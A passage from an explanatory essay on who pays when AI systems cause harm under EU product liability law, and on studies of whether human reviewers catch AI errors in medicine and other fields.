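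Proving a defect also becomes easier. A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of unusual body weights. The court can restrict who sees trade secrets. If the developer fails to disclose the required evidence, the court must presume that the program was defective. It must also presume this if the program obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect, such as bleeding when a program recommends too much blood thinner.

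A further presumption helps patients when a model is opaque. If the evidence is too complex for the patient to prove a defect even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect is *likely*, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, so a well-documented test programme is still a good defence.

Under the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias worried that nobody could fairly answer for a machine that learns, and the directive resolves that worry for compensation but not for blame. A hospital that builds its own dosing program can also count as its manufacturer, and may then have to pay even if it was not negligent.

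Manufacturers keep a *development risk defence*, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge of the time, even if the company's own engineers did not know of it. If testing on another 10,000 simulated patients would have revealed the error, the defence should fail. Finland plans to continue excluding it altogether, while Germany keeps it.

### Late national laws

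Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by late summer Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Germany has since become at least the fourth country to finish. Januschewsky reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that the Bundestag passed the law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Sweden's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

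The delay matters because a patient cannot sue a private company under a directive alone. Until the state puts the directive into national law, courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can, and the patient may have to sue the state for the delay.

National laws will also differ in detail. The law firm Covington (2025) notes that Germany's draft left certain medicines under a separate liability law, so a German patient might have to claim under one law for the blood thinner and another for the program that set the dose. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, but the rest of the UK does not have to.

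### Why the pension fund is left out

The directive would not help the pension fund recover its losses on the 400,000 shares. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. The directive excludes property used only for work and *pure economic loss*, meaning lost money that does not result from one of those kinds of damage. A private investor who lost her savings because an automated adviser misjudged her would therefore have no claim either.

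The directive might cover an unusual case in which a faulty trading app deleted the only file that unlocked a private investor's cryptocurrency, because she would have lost data and the directive covers the resulting financial losses. If the app instead sold the cryptocurrency at a very low price, she would lose no data and would have to rely on her contract or on negligence.

This exclusion is sensible because a single bad price can cost thousands of traders money, and many of those losses are someone else's gains. Strict liability for all of them could bankrupt a software company over an error that destroyed little real wealth. But the exclusion also means that contracts determine who bears a loss much more often in finance than in medicine. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses caused by an AI agent, and the directive does not change that.

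### Moving the bill by contract

A developer cannot limit by contract what it owes an injured patient under the directive. English law also prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury that its negligence causes. But businesses are largely free to agree among themselves who finally pays. They often use an *indemnity* (a promise to reimburse someone else's losses) or a cap on what one owes the other.

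Suppose the hospital pays €40,000 a year for the dosing program, and the hospital and the developer are both liable to the patient for the full €300,000. For simplicity, assume that neither can recover anything from the other except under their contract.

| Contract between hospital and developer | Final cost if the patient sues the hospital | Final cost if the patient sues the developer |
|---|---|---|
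| The developer indemnifies the hospital | Developer pays €300,000 | Developer pays €300,000 |
| The developer reimburses the hospital, up to one year's fee | Hospital pays €260,000, developer €40,000 | Developer pays €300,000 |
| The hospital indemnifies the developer | Hospital pays €300,000 | Hospital pays €300,000 |

The patient gets the same compensation under each contract, but the contract affects who has a reason to prevent the next overdose. If a check on units would cost €20,000 to write, the developer has little financial reason to write it under the last contract, beyond protecting its reputation and the risk that the hospital cannot pay. The hospital has a financial reason to want the check but cannot change the code. A large hospital group could refuse such a contract, but a small clinic may have to accept the developer's standard terms, even though it is the least able to test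 the program.

Under the directive, a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can also agree by contract not to reclaim compensation from that firm. A maker of infusion pumps could therefore buy a dosing module from a start-up without exposing the start-up to a reimbursement claim that might bankrupt it. The pump maker would still be liable to the patient.

### The AI liability rules Europe dropped

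In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in 2025. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but the directive would have made it easier for them to obtain evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, to link the defendant's fault to the AI's output. It covered any damage that national law compensates, so it might have helped a loan applicant who suffered discrimination, a harm the product directive does not cover.

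*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on an October debate in the European Parliament about reviving the withdrawn rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everybody expects the manufacturer to pay. The product directive already treats a dangerous program much like a dangerous charger, so her comparison supports that directive better than it supports another law. The stronger argument for another law is that the product directive gives no claim to a business whose records an AI agent destroys, or to an investor who loses only money.

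Van Sparrentak also wants a law that covers testing and development, because the product directive applies only once someone has marketed the product or put it into service. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, says several members of the Parliament see a gap in protection when AI companies' experiments harm people or businesses (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

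Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology work, has repeatedly called the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. The Act may prevent some injuries, but it does not compensate injured patients. The better argument against reviving the proposal is that victims can already sue under national negligence law, and that more rules would add legal costs for companies that have not yet adjusted to the product directive. The strength of that argument depends on how many victims lose only because they cannot prove what happened inside a model, and courts have decided hardly any such cases.

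### Paying without finding someone to blame

Several proposals would make compensation depend less on finding a careless person. A country could make the *deploying organisation strictly liable*, so that a hospital would pay for any injury its AI caused. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a similar rule for operators of high-risk AI. The best argument for strict liability is that the hospital chose the program, sets the doctors' workload and holds the records, and the patient knows whom to sue. The main difficulty is that the hospital could pay more for using the safer method. Suppose the program injures two patients in 10,000, while doctors working alone injure five, of whom only one can prove negligence. If compensation is €300,000 per patient, the hospital would pay €600,000 if it used the program and €300,000 if it didn't.

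*Joint liability* would let the patient collect everything from any company or hospital involved, and those parties would then divide the cost among themselves. The product directive already does this for manufacturers and the makers of defective components. If one party goes bankrupt, the patient can still collect from the others, but a hospital that was 10% to blame might have to pay the whole €300,000. That is harsh, though probably less so than leaving the patient with nothing, and the hospital can at least check a supplier's finances before it buys.

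New Zealand has gone furthest towards a *no-fault fund*. Its public accident scheme covers injuries from medical treatment without proof of negligence, and in return people generally cannot sue for compensation. A patient claiming from such a fund would not need an expert on neural networks, and a medical regulator could still discipline a careless doctor. Somebody would still have to decide whether the treatment or the disease caused the bleed. The larger problem is that a fund can weaken the incentive to prevent harm. If one recommended dose in 100,000 causes a €300,000 injury, a levy of €3 per dose would cover all the injuries. But a developer whose program causes a third as many injuries should pay only €1 per dose, and a fund that charges everyone the same does not reward the safer program. The product directive allows states to use compensation schemes, preferably funded without public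 money, when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

*Compulsory insurance* can reward safety, because an insurer can charge careful developers less and insist on a check for units before it covers them. It also ensures that a start-up can pay claims. EU law already requires makers of medical devices to have enough financial cover for their potential liability. But insurers have little claims history for pricing new AI systems, and many losses may occur at once. A faulty update that injured four patients in each of 500 hospitals would cost €600 million at €300,000 per patient, whereas 2,000 doctors are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same week. The Commission must report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance.

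If an AI had *legal personality*, a patient could sue it without having to work out which of the companies that built and modified it was responsible. The main difficulty, which the Law Commission raised, is that a judgment against an AI is worth no more than the AI's assets. Lawmakers could require the AI to carry insurance, but they could just as easily require the developer to insure instead.

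## Does the responsible person catch the machine's errors?

Insurance and compensation funds help a patient only after the overdose. Lawmakers also want a responsible person who will prevent it. This depends on the claims that a human who reviews a machine's proposals improves the decisions, and that personal liability makes that human a better reviewer. Researchers have tested the first claim many times, but the second only rarely, and apparently never with a real lawsuit or fine at stake.

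### What people have to answer for

*Accountability and automation bias* (2000) reports the experiment closest to the second claim. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task and a computer aid that told them when to respond to events. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event or gave an instruction that contradicted the other instruments. Psychologists call it an *error of omission* when someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and an *error of commission* when someone follows the machine's wrong advice.

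The researchers told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance. Others had to justify their accuracy, their speed, or how well they tracked a moving target, and one group did not have to justify anything. Students accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer of these errors. Accountability for speed or tracking did not reduce them in the same way.

What a person is held accountable for therefore matters a great deal. A doctor is legally liable for a wrong dose. But if a manager asks every day how many doses the doctor has approved, and a court reviews the accuracy of those doses once in a career, the doctor is in much the same position as the students who were held accountable for speed.

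The study traced errors of omission to lapses in attention, and errors of commission partly to a belief that the aid had better judgment. Expecting to have to justify their decisions may make people more attentive, but it is less likely to change that belief, especially when the aid is better most of the time.

Later results are mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students who had been told they were accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some experienced airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more and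 made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable. An experimenter's instructions may also add little to the strong sense of responsibility pilots already have, and the same could be true of doctors.

Participants in these experiments were accountable in that they had to explain themselves to a researcher, but they could not lose a licence or be made to pay damages. The evidence therefore supports answerability more directly than liability. In a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two earlier published studies of accountability in people who supervise automation, both with a researcher present. Nobody knew how long the effect lasted. A manager's review of last week's decisions with a doctor resembles the experiments more closely than a trial three years later does.

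Wilkins also cites a review of research on accountability in general. It found that accountability helps most when people learn, before they decide, that they will have to justify themselves, and when they don't know what their audience wants to hear. Doctors meet the first condition, because they know in advance that they can be sued. But mock jurors tend to be kinder to doctors who agreed with the AI, and a doctor who knows this can satisfy jurors by agreeing.

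Many psychologists favor holding people accountable for how they decide rather than for the outcome, because fear of a bad result can make people think less carefully. In negligence cases, courts do examine how the doctor decided, but usually only after a patient has been harmed.

More basically, a threat may not prevent something people do not mean to do. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes over-reliance on AI as typically unintentional. A doctor who never noticed the recorded weight did not choose to ignore it, so the prospect of a lawsuit had no decision to influence at that moment. But it could have influenced an earlier decision, such as whether to make a habit of reading the weight before the dose.

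There is some indirect evidence that people are more likely to catch a machine's errors when they have a stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check. But experts also know more than online workers, so the difference may be due to motivation, skill or both.

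### A reviewer who adds almost nothing

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a related experiment that better tests whether a human improves decisions. In the experiment, 80 students did a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to. Half the students had a computer aid, which failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but the other instruments were always accurate.

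The aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. But students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

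The aid was right about 88 events, so a machine that carried out its own instructions would have scored 88. The student reviewers scored less than one event higher. They responded correctly to between five and six of the 12 events where the aid failed, but got about five events wrong where the aid had been right. The students were also steering, which makes this a harsh test, but a doctor who approves doses usually has other things to do too.

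### Radiologists who trusted a fake AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested whether expertise protects people from accepting a machine's errors. Their 27 radiologists used a standard scale to grade how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, after seeing a grade attributed to a new but fictitious AI system. The first ten suggested grades were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

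*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by radiologists' experience. The least experienced graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested grade was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced graded 82.3% correctly when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have graded 70% of the last 40 mammograms correctly. At the rates above, the least experienced would have graded about 62% of those 40 correctly, and the most experienced about 71%.

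A real product would probably not survive if 30% of its suggestions were wrong, and radiologists often disagree about these grades even without AI. The experiment also compared radiologists' performance with good and bad suggestions, not with their performance working alone. It is still strong evidence that a specialist's approval can be a very weak check. RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* reports Dratsch as saying that making users feel accountable can reduce the bias, but this experiment did not vary accountability.

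*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever was better alone. It tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

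### Doctors and language models

Early trials of language models fitted that pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who could use a language model did little better than those who could not, although the model by itself scored higher than either group. But in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, though doctors with AI still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

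Other trials planted errors in the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports on one in which 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six invented patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Despite the course, doctors whose version contained deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower than those whose version had none.

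Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined when doctors defer to a program's answers. They built a program that answers questions about skin disease and cites medical sources. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology answered 16 questions each and could revise each answer after seeing the program's answer and citations. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

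Checking a program's citations is what a careful reviewer should do, but here it often led doctors to give up a right answer. In 48 decisions, the doctor had started with the right answer and the program gave a different one. The doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the program, but in only eight of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the questions with persuasive citations may also have been harder.

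The program was also more accurate than the doctors reviewing it. It was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%), compared with 82.6% for the doctors after they had seen its answers. It was right in 171 of the 215 decisions that the doctors initially got wrong and 473 of the 521 that they initially got right. A law requiring a doctor to approve each answer would have made the answers slightly less accurate. However, these were multiple-choice questions, and a real patient may have signs, such as a rash, that nobody has described in words.

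Intensive-care doctors did much better in a study with a weaker program. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American doctors what doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure they would give in six difficult sepsis cases. Five experts had already rated every possible choice. Doctors who saw a single recommended treatment made the best choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation.

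The table compares the three studies that allow a comparison of people, machine and both together.

| Study | Measure | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, students | Correct responses to 100 events | 83.7 | 88 | 88.7 |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | Correct answers | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, intensive care | Best treatment chosen | 47.1% | 31.8% | 56.3% |

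The reviewers made a large difference only in the intensive-care study, where they had knowledge the machine lacked. Even there, the improvement over doctors working without AI was not statistically significant. The doctors moved towards the recommended treatment about as much when it was poor as when it was good. This did less harm than it could have because they often chose a treatment close to a poor recommendation rather than the recommendation itself. The AI apparently made one doctor feel accountable without any legal requirement. The doctor reported thinking longer about the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

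When the researchers evaluated the same program's advice on the records of 6,928 past patients, it had done better than the original doctors, except in some kinds of complicated case. A human reviewer could therefore help with some patients and be a hindrance with others, but a law that requires approval of every treatment applies to all of them. A dosing program may also be more accurate on average than any doctor, but a doctor who sees the patient can notice an error in the data, such as a weight wrongly recorded as 154 kilograms.

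### More cancers found with fewer readings

A breast screening trial in Sweden shows that radiologists and AI can work well together in real care. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI sorted the scans into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

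Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard method. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, so AI found more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. Some cancers are found between screenings, because the screening missed them or they grew afterwards. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI method also reduced the radiologists' workload.

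This trial is far better evidence about patients than any experiment with invented cases. However, it cannot show whether responsibility made the radiologists more careful, because radiologists were responsible for the result in both groups. It also cannot show how much the radiologists added to the AI, because no group had its scans read by AI alone. To find out, researchers would have to vary what radiologists had to answer for and, separately, let AI clear some scans without a radiologist. The trial does establish that one radiologist can be enough for many scans when the AI is good, so adding more responsible people is not always the safest choice.

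### What makes a check work

Human review sometimes works and sometimes fails, so the conditions of the review matter more than the mere presence of a person. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes the evidence on one such condition, time pressure, as ambiguous and suggests that its effect depends on the task. A doctor cannot read a 30-page file in ten seconds, but once there is enough time to read it, more time may not help a doctor who already believes the program.

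In an experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. Hospital software can easily create this problem by letting a doctor approve a dose with one click but asking for a written reason to change it. Asking for a short reason in both cases would make agreeing no easier than disagreeing. The European markets regulator's advice on overriding soft blocks similarly makes the risky option take some effort.

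Reviewers can also form their own opinion before they see the machine's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. Suppose the blood thinner requires one milligram per kilogram of body weight. A doctor who has looked at the patient and written down "about 70 mg" will notice when the program recommends 154 mg, while one who sees the program's figure first may just look for reasons to accept it.

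Recording an answer before seeing the program's only partly solves the problem. The dermatology doctors did this, and most still abandoned a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the program. Working out an answer first also takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save. For a dose, a rough estimate is a sensible compromise because it takes seconds and catches the large errors that do the most harm.

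According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations of a machine's output can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make checking the output easy compared with doing the whole task. For example, a doctor can check a recommended dose at a glance if the screen shows "154 kg × 1 mg" next to it, whereas three paragraphs of fluent reasoning about the patient's clotting risk may only make the dose look better supported.

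Reviewers also need to know *how often and where the machine is wrong*. A general warning does little. Skitka's students thought about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong, three times the true rate, and still followed most of the wrong ones. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the advice on three of the cases contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a rating and a traffic-light colour based on the judgment of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

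It is unclear from the trial whether the general figure or the traffic light produced the effect, though the students' behaviour suggests the traffic light. If so, other models detected many of the errors and showed the doctor where to look. That is a good way to catch errors, but if all three models make the same mistake, a green light could mislead the doctor just as a convincing citation did.

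*Feedback* lets reviewers learn when to trust the machine. A trader usually finds out within days whether a sale was a mistake. A loan officer sees which approved borrowers fail to repay but never finds out which refused applicants would have repaid, so has little chance to learn that the program is too harsh on people who have been in hospital. There seem to be few experiments on how traders or loan officers override algorithms. In accounting, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that it is unclear whether learning an algorithm's accuracy changes people's reliance the way learning a human adviser's accuracy does, particularly when people are more accountable for the decision. Until someone tests loan officers directly, a bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants its program would narrowly refuse and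 show its officers who repaid.

The last condition is *authority to refuse*. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* observes that when an organisation treats its AI as authoritative, it signals to staff that oversight is impossible or unnecessary. The target that managers at UnitedHealth's subsidiary allegedly set for nursing stays would send that signal clearly. A reviewer held to such a target might not correct the errors they find.

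These conditions also affect how well liability works. In the earlier example, where 2% of proposals were wrong, a £20 check that found half the errors was worth £50 to the trader. If the check finds only a fifth of them, about the share of wrong suggestions that the least experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted, it is worth £20, exactly its cost. A trader who cannot tell good proposals from bad ones gains almost nothing by checking. A better screen can therefore make liability more effective without a larger penalty, which would not itself improve the screen.

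### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which most of the evidence contradicts. They also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because they seem to offer protection. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the human who was supposed to prevent it.

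Green would put the burden on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead. In 2025 Green gave the Financial Times a practical reason to doubt human overseers, who have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

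The scholars Ruschemeier and Hondrich similarly argue that the legal line between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort a decision that a human formally controls (Tech Policy Press, *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*). *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical AI, points out that developers expect doctors to take responsibility for every output, even though the models cannot reliably indicate when an output is uncertain. This resembles the shift of blame that Green describes in government, but it involves private companies.

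The intensive-care study is the best evidence against Green's general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Its doctors received poor advice in most cases and still chose far better than the program would have. The claim is therefore too strong, since people can oversee some algorithms in some settings. But this supports oversight rules less than it seems to, because very few of them require anyone to check whether people can oversee the algorithm in the setting where it is used.

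A defender of oversight could also say that a reviewer's job is not only to catch errors, since people like the loan applicant who was in hospital need someone to hear them. Green's proposal would allow this, because an agency could keep a human for appeals and stop presenting that person as the safeguard against bad outputs.

The objection about cost is harder to answer, because testing human review takes money and delays useful software, and hospitals have never had to prove that doctors working without a program catch their own mistakes. It would be odd to demand more evidence for a doctor with a good dosing program than for one with a pocket calculator. But a hospital that buys a program because "a doctor approves every dose" is relying on that doctor for safety, so it is fair to ask how many errors the doctor catches. Suppose the program gets 100 of 10,000 doses wrong and doctors catch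 40 of those. The other 60 reach patients, and whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many wrong doses patients received before. Within a month, the hospital could estimate what share of errors its doctors catch by planting some, as an employer might do to keep traders checking.
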